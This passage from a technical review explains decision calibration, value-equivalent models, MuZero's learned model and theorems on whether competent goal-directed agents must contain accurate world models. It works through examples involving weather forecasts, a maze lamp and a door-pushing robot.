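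This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the proof uses only the averages for the decision in question. Suppose that forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45 for snow are equally common, but it snows on 20 percent of the days with the first forecast and 60 percent of the days with the second. The driver fits chains on all of them, and the average forecast of 0.40 is correct. The driver's average loss is 0.18, as expected, compared with 0.28 for leaving the chains off every day. But a driver who knew that it snows on only 20 percent of the days with a 0.35 forecast would leave the chains off on those days and cut the average loss to 0.13.

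In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show that a driver who hasn't found this out should still follow the forecast. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case, over all realities consistent with what the decision-maker knows about the forecaster's calibration. If the decision-maker knows that the forecasts are decision-calibrated for the decision at hand, the best policy is to act as if they were correct. Learning that the forecaster meets some stricter standard wouldn't change that policy.

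### The recalibration algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that repairs an existing forecaster, using a set of cases with known outcomes:

1. Search for the division of the forecasts into K groups that has the largest total error.
2. If that total is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the average difference between outcome and forecast in each group.
4. Add that difference to every forecast in the group, adjust any result that is no longer a valid probability, and return to step 1.

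In the weather example, the algorithm would add 0.2 to rain and subtract 0.2 from snow, which corrects the forecast in one pass. In general, each pass reduces the mean squared error by at least ε²/K, so the algorithm must stop within roughly K/ε² passes. For three actions and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 300 passes.

In practice the algorithm can be much faster. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a network that classified images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90 percent accuracy. They used 500 randomly generated loss functions, each with three possible actions. The gap between expected and actual loss shrank within about five passes, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the algorithm helped less and was more prone to overfitting.

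Step 1 is the hard part because finding the worst division may take far too much computing, though *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* shows that a modest amount of data is enough. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the running time can't be polynomial in the number of outcomes, assuming that a certain class of random constraint problems is hard. According to *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025), even measuring decision calibration with only two actions takes time exponential in the number of outcomes. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundaries between groups with gradual ones and searched by gradient descent, which can miss the worst division.

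### The worst loss over all decisions

A forecaster may not know what people will use the forecasts for. For this case, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much payoff people could lose by trusting a miscalibrated forecaster of yes/no events. For a given decision, they compute how much higher a person's payoff would be if each forecast were replaced with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

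For snow in the example, the calibration decision loss is 1/3. This worst case arises from a decision whose cutoff equals the forecast. Suppose fitting chains is worth 1 if it snows and 0 otherwise, while going without them is worth 2/3 if it doesn't snow and 0 otherwise. At a forecast of 0.4 the two options look equally good, so the driver may well fit the chains. Chains are really worth 0.2 on average, which is 1/3 less than the 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 from going without.

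The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between forecasts and real frequencies. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 0.4 when the frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who acts only on forecasts above 0.5 loses nothing. The calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives examples close to both limits, so an expected calibration error of 0.05 could mean a worst loss of about 0.0025 or as much as 0.10. The loss can be that low because errors spread over many forecasts can't all affect a single decision.

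Tiny calibration errors can also lead to very bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50 percent, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent makes the wrong choice every day.

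This sensitivity makes the calibration decision loss impossible to check from data. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast occurs twice, so in hindsight one can "correct" each forecast to the outcome that followed it. The forecaster then appears to have a loss of at least 1/9, however large the sample. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both cover everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster.

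In recent work, Gopalan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting which corrections count. A finite sample is enough if corrections must preserve the order of forecasts, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one, but not if they only have to be smooth. This limit leaves some real losses uncounted. In experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, a measure based on order-preserving corrections stopped tracking the real loss when the best correction changed the order.

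Bairaktari and colleagues instead have people round each forecast at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, such as the nearest multiple of 25 percent above or below, and act on the result. Their measure includes all corrections to the rounded forecasts, and its estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√T with T observations, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for earlier measures with an equally broad guarantee. In the umbrella example, a grid of 0, 50 and 100 percent would round nearly every forecast to 50 percent, which is the correct probability.

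So a sample can show that a forecaster is safe for all bounded decisions only if people ignore small differences between forecasts or the investigator leaves out some possible corrections.

### An agent that issues no forecast

All of this work starts with a stated forecast. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, introduces calibration for an agent that is given a fixed predictor and chooses the best action according to it. A reward-only agent instead uses one network to turn observations into actions, and that network need not contain a forecast.

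The closest parallel is calibration given the action taken. In the proof of Proposition 2, Zhao and colleagues show that for each action a that the decision-maker ever takes,

E[Ŷ | a] = E[Y | a]

so on the occasions when the decision-maker takes that action, the average forecast matches the real frequencies. A well-trained agent satisfies something similar. If reward has taught it when to fit snow chains, it must snow on at least 30 percent of the days when it fits them, or it would earn more by leaving them off. On the other days, it must snow at most 30 percent of the time.

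But these limits apply to the weather, and we still don't know the agent's credence, since any credence above the cutoff leads to the same choice. An investigator could fill the gap by treating the frequencies of the outcomes that accompany each action as the agent's credences. Those credences would be perfectly calibrated by construction, even for an agent that acted at random, so they would be no evidence of what the agent believes. For example, if the lamp in the maze is bright half the time whichever way the agent turns, this method gives every agent a credence of 0.5 in "bright", including an agent that can't see the lamp.

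The parallel also fails for coherence, because decision calibration is defined only for coherent forecasts and so can't be a reason to expect coherence. The left side of the condition uses an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast, which is possible only if the probabilities add up to 1. It is therefore undefined for the agent with credences of 0.45 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather, which add up to 1.35.

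Training on reward is also no substitute for the recalibration algorithm, which sees the outcome in every case and corrects the forecast for all outcomes at once. Reward from picnics alone would never move an agent's credences in rain and snow from 0.1 and 0.4 towards 0.3 and 0.2.

An agent learns more about probabilities if it learns values, because a value is a forecast of reward. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proves that learning a policy's value function is equivalent to learning a calibrated predictor of eventual success. As with the umbrella, correct values for the snow-chain decision would imply the correct 0.2 chance of snow, but not how the other 0.8 is divided between sun and rain.

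Agents that plan with a separate predictive model output probabilities about the world, and *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that recalibrating such a model improves its estimates of reward and the agent's performance. Language models can also output probabilities when prompted. But neither kind of system is a reward-only agent. To get a forecast from a reward-only agent, an investigator would have to decode it with a probe. The probe is trained on real outcomes, so its forecast could be well calibrated even if the agent's memory contained nothing about the fact.

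## Working out what a multi-step task leaves undetermined

In the snow-chain decision, every outcome brings its loss immediately, but most steps in the T-Maze bring no reward and are worth taking only because of where they lead. An agent that estimates values in such a task needs some information about the consequences of its actions. The Bellman update, the calculation behind most value learning, shows how much it needs.

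### The Bellman update

Start with a policy π and any guess v at the value of each state. The Bellman update replaces the guess for a state s with

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the possible next states. Here r is the expected immediate reward, p is the probability of each next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The new estimate is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value expected after it. With repeated updates, the estimates converge to the policy's true values from any starting guess.

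Suppose γ is 0.9 and the maze agent always turns the correct way. If every estimate starts at 0, the first update gives the junction a value of 4. The second gives the square before the junction 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the third gives the square before that 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24.

An agent can estimate these updates from the rewards it receives, as the network in the T-Maze study did, or it can learn a model (estimated rewards and transition probabilities) and compute the updates from that. A model records what the agent expects each action to lead to, so we can ask which mistakes in it would change an update.

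### Models that give the same updates

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value-equivalent for chosen sets of policies and value functions if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, X, Y or Z, and brings no immediate reward. Leaving out the discount, the true model and a false one compare as follows:

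| | X | Y | Z | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 10 | 10 | 0 | |
| True probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Probability in the false model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 |

The false model gives X three times its true probability and Y a fifth of its true probability. An agent that plans with it still gets the correct value, because X and Y are worth the same, so only their total probability matters. The picnicker's forecast worked for the same reason.

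Now suppose Y's value falls to 4. The true expected value becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, but the false model gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4. If another action always yields 5, the agent should take it, but the false model would lead it to refuse.

No other model could pass both tests. Values of 10, 10 and 0 require the probabilities of X and Y to add up to 0.7. When Y is worth 4 instead, ten times the probability of X plus four times the probability of Y must equal 4. The only solution is 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y.

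### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

The same thing happens in larger environments. In each state, every pairing of a policy with a value function gives one linear equation that the model must satisfy. The true model satisfies all of these equations, and each independent equation rules out some false models.

Grimm and colleagues showed that with S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the transition probabilities can still vary in at most S × (S × A − m × k) dimensions. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 transition probabilities. Four policies are enough to cover the actions if each always takes a different one. Each additional independent value function then lowers the limit by 400, so 100 of them leave only the true model. Theorems showing that a world model can be recovered from a competent agent also rely on a wide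 range of tasks.

A new value function narrows the set only if it isn't a combination of the old ones. Doubling the values to 20, 20 and 0 wouldn't rule out the false model, because it and the true model would both give 14.

An agent's network may also be too small to represent the true model, in which case a false model can be the better choice. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and trained some to fit the observed transitions and others to give correct updates. The models trained to give correct updates generally led to better policies in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task.

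### Why the lamp can remain undetermined

The set shrinks to the true model only if the value functions include arbitrary ones, such as one that gives a higher value to states with a bright lamp. In the maze, such a function arises only if the agent's own behaviour depends on the lamp.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the arbitrary functions and required only that a model give the correct value function for each policy in a chosen set. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every possible policy. In experiments with the four rooms, one such model included diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors balanced out, so it gave the correct value for every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with any model that gives the correct value for every policy yields an optimal policy.

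They also prove that if a feature of the environment does not affect the value of any policy in the set, a model can give that feature any behaviour. For policies that ignore the lamp, a model could have it permanently bright or flashing at every step and still be correct about the reward. The floor tile that shows whether the treasure is worth 4 or 2 is different, because it changes the value of any policy that reaches the treasure.

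This result depends on which policies are in the set. If one policy is to turn up when the lamp is bright and down when it's dim, its expected reward depends on the lamp, so a model needs information about the lamp to evaluate it correctly. An untrained network might follow this policy by accident, but a trained one has no reason to, and its later experience gives it few chances to correct errors about what the policy would earn.

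### What values require and what actions require

As in the floor tile example, a policy can merge two histories that have the same best action but different expected returns, while an accurate value function must keep them separate.

The reverse can also happen. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To choose correctly, it needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point, without discounting, and the agent never makes a mistake. With three parts left, the value is 3 whether the next part is sound or defective. The value therefore depends on the number of parts left, which doesn't affect the correct choice, but not on whether the next part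 is defective, which does.

As *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains, the values of states aren't enough to find the best action if the agent doesn't know how the environment works. The values of actions are enough. This gives different predictions for three common kinds of agent:

- **Value-based agents** estimate the return from each available action, including bad ones. Training therefore gives them a reason to track even Color, the variable in the grid world of Walsh and colleagues that affects only a pointless action. They need only the expected return, so a value of 7 doesn't tell them how likely X and Y are.
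- **Policy-gradient agents**, in their simplest form, make an action more likely if high reward followed it. They produce no estimate of the return that training could correct, so they can merge all histories that share a best action.
- **Actor-critic agents** train a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic, which helps to judge the actor's choices. If the two share a network, correcting the critic also changes the memory that the actor uses. If they have separate networks, the actor can lack information that the critic has, and a developer who keeps only the actor loses that information.

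Garcin and colleagues measured the effect of giving the actor and critic separate networks in Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network had 96 percent less information for telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones, and the critic's had 324 percent more. But information about value rose almost as much in the actor's network (37 percent) as in the critic's (41 percent). An actor may therefore still carry information about a fact it doesn't need.

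### How MuZero learns its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that matched the best earlier programs at board games without using the games' rules to plan. It learns a model and uses it to search through possible futures, but it is not trained to predict what it will see.

MuZero has three parts. A representation network turns an observation into an internal state. A dynamics network takes an internal state and an action and produces a reward and the next internal state. A prediction network estimates an internal state's value and suggests a policy. The search uses the suggested policy to decide which actions to explore, and the estimated values to judge the states it reaches.

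For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes the observation at its start. It then runs the dynamics network forward through the actions it really took. At each imagined step, the training procedure makes three comparisons:

- the predicted reward with the reward MuZero received
- the predicted policy with how often the search tried each action
- the predicted value with the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them (in board games, with the final result)

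MuZero adjusts all three of its networks together to reduce the differences between its predictions and their targets. Training never compares an imagined state with the next observation, so the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that help it plan. Since all of its targets come from rewards and its own search, MuZero is a reward-only agent with an explicit model.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues show that training a simplified MuZero also reduces the model's error about values, but only for MuZero's current policy. Their guarantee that planning will be optimal requires the model to have correct values for every deterministic policy. When they also trained MuZero on the values of its own past policies, its median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

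### Testing MuZero on unfamiliar policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies unlike those that produced its training data. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards that would actually follow with those the model predicted.

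They began with the policy each agent was following. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon approached the number of steps MuZero predicts ahead in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that generated their data.

He and colleagues then evaluated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another stage. Errors were smallest when the stages matched, and early models were badly wrong about later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over five steps.

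These errors limited planning. In one test, the search ran without guidance from the learned policy and evaluated positions by random play inside the model. This worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true model, and failed completely in the other two games. Guidance from the learned policy improved the results. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that this guidance kept the search among actions for which the model was more accurate.

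The study included no models trained to predict observations, so it doesn't show that learning from reward alone caused the errors. Such models can fail in a similar way. *WorldGym* (2025) used one to evaluate robot-control policies. When the researchers added noise to a policy that had supplied some of the training data, the model greatly overestimated how well the noisy versions would perform, although it still ranked them correctly.

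### Later measurements

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. They added a network that turned MuZero's internal states back into pictures, and studied it in two board games and three Atari games. Errors again grew with the number of imagined steps. In Go, some imagined values were too high and others too low, so averaging them during the search cancelled part of the error.

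In Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row, the search included impossible positions, some with a stone placed on an occupied point and others that continued after the game was over. The values still remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. These agents weren't trained only on reward, since learning to reproduce the pictures also shaped their internal states.

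More recent work deliberately trains models on values alone. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) does this for simulated robots that learn from recordings to reach a goal. Its model's only training signal was a return calculated from the number of steps left to the goal. Hu and Xu compared it with a version trained to predict its own next internal state. On four sets of tasks, the second version reduced the prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but its success rate didn't improve on any. On one set it fell from 78.4 to 28.0 percent, and on another from 79.2 percent to zero.

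The fall to zero is weak evidence against accurate prediction. That network had learned to produce nearly the same internal state for every input, which is easy to predict but useless, and other methods include safeguards against this. The other results show that a model can support good plans even when its imagined states differ greatly from the ones it computes from real observations. But the policy in *VPFlow* also learns by imitating recorded actions, so the complete system isn't trained on reward alone.

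Random environments create a further problem, which He and colleagues avoided by using deterministic ones. *λ-models* (2023) proves that MuZero's way of learning its model and values together is biased when the environment is random, even if the true model is among those it could learn. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of methods and proposes corrections.

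The X, Y and Z example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a model draws one of the three states at random, and training penalises the squared difference between its value and the value of the state that really occurs. With the original values, the true model draws a state worth 10 when the real one is worth 0, or the reverse, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so its average penalty is 0.42 × 100 = 42. A model that always predicts X is wrong only when Z occurs, so its average is 30. Training would favour this model over the true one, although it values the action at 10 instead of 7.

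### False models and incoherent models

A model that always predicts X is false but coherent, because it gives X a probability of 1 and the other states 0, which is a valid probability distribution. The model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 is also coherent, and an agent could use it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule without contradicting itself.

Such an agent might never discover its mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a result from economics about an agent that updates its beliefs correctly but considers only false models. The agent can settle permanently on one of these models because its own choices never produce the data that would contradict it.

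Value equivalence can't show that an agent's beliefs are coherent, because its definition covers only models with valid probabilities. Without that restriction, incoherent models can also give correct values. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 for X, Y and Z add up to 1.3, but they still give the correct value, 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 7. Grimm and colleagues mention an older class of models, TD models, that can predict a policy's values correctly with transition weights that aren't probabilities.

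Changing the task can expose one or both kinds of error. If the values of X, Y and Z all rise by 1, the true expected value becomes 8. The incoherent weights give 8.3, so training could correct them, but the false probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 still give the correct value. Lowering Y's value to 4 exposes both errors. If a network stores its information about the lamp separately from everything that affects its value estimates, training after either change would not correct that information.

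He and colleagues compared predictions with real rewards, so they tested whether MuZero's model was accurate. A test of its coherence would compare the model's outputs with each other. For example, the value it assigns to a state should equal the reward it predicts for the next step plus the discounted value it assigns to the predicted next state, averaged over the actions its policy might take. This check covers only predictions about reward. MuZero has no output for the lamp, so an investigator would again need a probe to look for beliefs about it.

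## Judging how much a broad range of tasks forces an agent to know

MuZero learns one game at a time, and the maze agent only looks for its treasure. If an agent can pursue many goals in the same environment, a fact that is useless for one goal may determine the best way to reach another. Each new value function narrowed the set of models that gave correct updates, and each new goal might similarly narrow the set of mistakes the agent can make without losing reward. The strongest argument against the view that reward leaves most beliefs unconstrained is that an agent that does well at enough different goals must have an accurate model of its environment.

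Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a model of its world. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can do without a model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the "model" in the 1970 theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state, and they prove a stronger result.

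*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment, though not necessarily all of them. Richens and colleagues use the term more precisely, for an estimate of every transition probability with a known limit on the error.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal as input, and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

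A goal is a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal requires the agent to do something, such as reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative.

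The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54 percent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what its network looks like.

### Turning competence into bets

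Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30 percent of pushes and then swings shut. The robot's goal is to switch on either a green or a red light, then push the door ten times. If it chose green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it chose red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its choice of light is therefore a bet on how often the door will open.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better bet |
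|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

The best possible robot changes its bet at k = 3. An investigator who knows nothing about the door can set the goal with each value of k in turn, watch only the first action, and stop at the first k for which the robot bets on "at most k". The investigator then subtracts one half from that k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete model.

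Each value of k sets a cutoff on the door's probability, as each ticket price did for the chance of rain. More pushes would give finer cutoffs than ten do, since with ten the robot would change its bet at k = 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35.

An imperfect robot may change its bet in the wrong place. If δ is 0.4, the robot may bet on "at most 2", because 0.38 is more than 60 percent of 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.15. The robot still can't bet on "more than 3", because 0.35 is less than 60 percent of 0.65.

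Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the number of attempts, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the error is at most 0.048 with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.145 for 100 pushes and 0.0145 for 10,000. So even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model, provided it keeps up that rate on very long goals. With so many pushes, nearly every bet is almost certain to win or almost certain to lose, and an agent that chose the losing side would fall below that rate.

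The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the formula with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, collected by acting at random, with ten agents for each amount. The average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with the least experience and the shortest goals, and 0.031 for those with the most experience and long goals.

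Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The procedure still worked because they did well on average.

However, these agents weren't trained only on reward. Each one learned an explicit model from its recorded experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one, but it doesn't test whether training on reward would have produced one. For agents with 500 steps of experience, longer goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because a recovered model can't be more accurate than the agent's own.

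### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as many trained policies do, but δ must be below 1/2. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, and for the door, with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.048 to about 0.074.

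Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot might choose between having the door open on the next push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. The door opens on the next push with probability 0.3. Three failures in a row are more likely than that, at 0.7³ = 0.343, but four are less likely, at 0.240. The best robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. These two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

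The extension to partial observability is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the agent can make its first bet and then wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It needs to know only which bet is better, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result changes if goals refer to observations instead. If all states look alike, an agent can then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

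In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that episodes restart, so an investigator can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

### When competence holds only on average

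A real agent is usually good at most goals and bad at a few, so *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits only the average regret. Regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses.

The argument starts with a single pair of opposite bets. The better one wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, where m is called the margin. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its chance of success is

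V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m, so

regret = 2mw ÷ (½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

With a margin of 0.3, the fraction is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 chooses the wrong bet with probability 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. With a margin of 0.05, the same regret would allow a probability of 0.275. With a margin of 0.01, it allows any probability, because even an agent that always chose wrongly would have a regret of less than 0.04. Regret is therefore strong evidence of how an agent chooses on clear-cut bets, but almost no evidence of how it chooses on close ones.

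To estimate a transition probability from an agent that chooses at random, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over every k, subtracts one half, and divides by n. If the result is outside the range from 0 to 1, Nayebi uses whichever of 0 or 1 is closer. For the best possible robot at the door, the sum is 3 and the estimate is again 0.25.

Theorem 1 concerns the average error of these estimates over all transitions. If the average regret over all transitions and all values of k is at most r, then for any margin γ between 0 and ½ (a different quantity from the discount γ), the average error is at most

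t/√n + r/c, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The first part allows for bets with margins below γ, and the proof assumes that the agent gets all of those wrong. The number of such bets grows only as √n, so their share of all the bets shrinks as 1/√n. The second part covers the remaining bets, where the formula for a single bet limits how often the agent can be wrong.

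With γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 2/3. For an average regret of 0.05 and goals with 100 attempts, the limit is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.017 + 0.075, or about 0.09. Further attempts barely lower the limit, because regret alone contributes 0.075. A larger γ would reduce regret's contribution but require more attempts, and the contribution would stay above 0.05 because c is always less than 1.

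This floor reflects a real possibility. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent could bet perfectly on 1,900 of them and treat the other 100 transitions, which never happen, as certain. Its average regret would be 0.05, and so would its average error on very long goals. Richens and colleagues rule this out by requiring some competence at every goal. An investigator who knows only an average can't tell which facts the agent has wrong.

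Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state and bet on their future observations. Bets between an event and its opposite then reveal even less. Suppose a hidden state makes all later observations 0 with probability r, and all 1 otherwise. The best bets are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't tell the two cases apart from even a perfect agent's choices.

The remedy is to let the agent bet on either the event or a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat the offer with K evenly spaced chances. The mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is then at most 2r + 1/(4K²), where r is now the average regret. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent. For an agent with an average regret of 0.05, the limit rises to 0.32, which is too loose to be much use.

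### What remains unconstrained

The theorems don't apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. An agent that must reach a room on its next move needs to know which door is more likely to lead there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any information about a transition probability from such an agent's policy alone, because the actions might all have the same effect, and then every policy would be optimal whatever that effect was. In Nayebi's version, if the door is pushed only once, the only informative bet is on whether it is more likely than not to open. This bet has the same cutoff of 1/2 as the maze agent's choice at its junction.

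Nayebi says explicitly that a distinction is also unconstrained if no goal tests it. The theorem about memory shows why. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.25, but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent must bet the same way after both, so it will often be wrong after at least one. If such cases make up a given share of the tests, the average regret is at least a third of that share. A maze agent that forgot the signal would therefore lose a lot of reward. If no bet depends on the lamp, the share for the lamp is zero, and so is the minimum regret from forgetting it.

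This theorem sets a minimum but no maximum on what an agent remembers. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret will have matching memories, apart from the labels, but the proof assumes that neither agent keeps distinctions it doesn't need. A real network might keep many such distinctions, including information about the lamp.

An agent can know all the transition probabilities and still not know counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi's proof compares two environments, which can be pictured as a pair of buttons and a hidden coin toss. In the first environment, both buttons will turn on a light if the coin lands heads, and neither will if it lands tails. In the second, only the left button will work on heads, and only the right one on tails. Each button works half the time in both environments.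 If the agent presses the left button and the light comes on, the right button would also have worked in the first environment but not in the second. No goal of the kind used in these theorems can reveal which environment the agent believes it is in, because both have the same transition probabilities.

### Whether a trained agent meets the conditions

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls the goals in these proofs unnatural and instead calculates how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, because each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal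 in an equal share of environments.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, since the 20 probabilities for each of the 100 state-action pairs must add up to 1. An optimal policy for one reward therefore reveals about a fortieth of a bit per probability, whereas competence at a full range of long goals reveals all the probabilities to high precision. The network behind the policy may hold more information than its choices reveal, but Harwood and colleagues' result shows that a single task requires an agent to know very little.

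The maze agent is much closer to the single-reward case. It has one goal, it can't see the whole state, and it can't move the treasure from one arm to the other, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Agents trained on many goals come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Richens and colleagues cite several that can follow new instructions written in the same formal language as their goals. Their proof also needs only a small part of the goals, about n for each transition.

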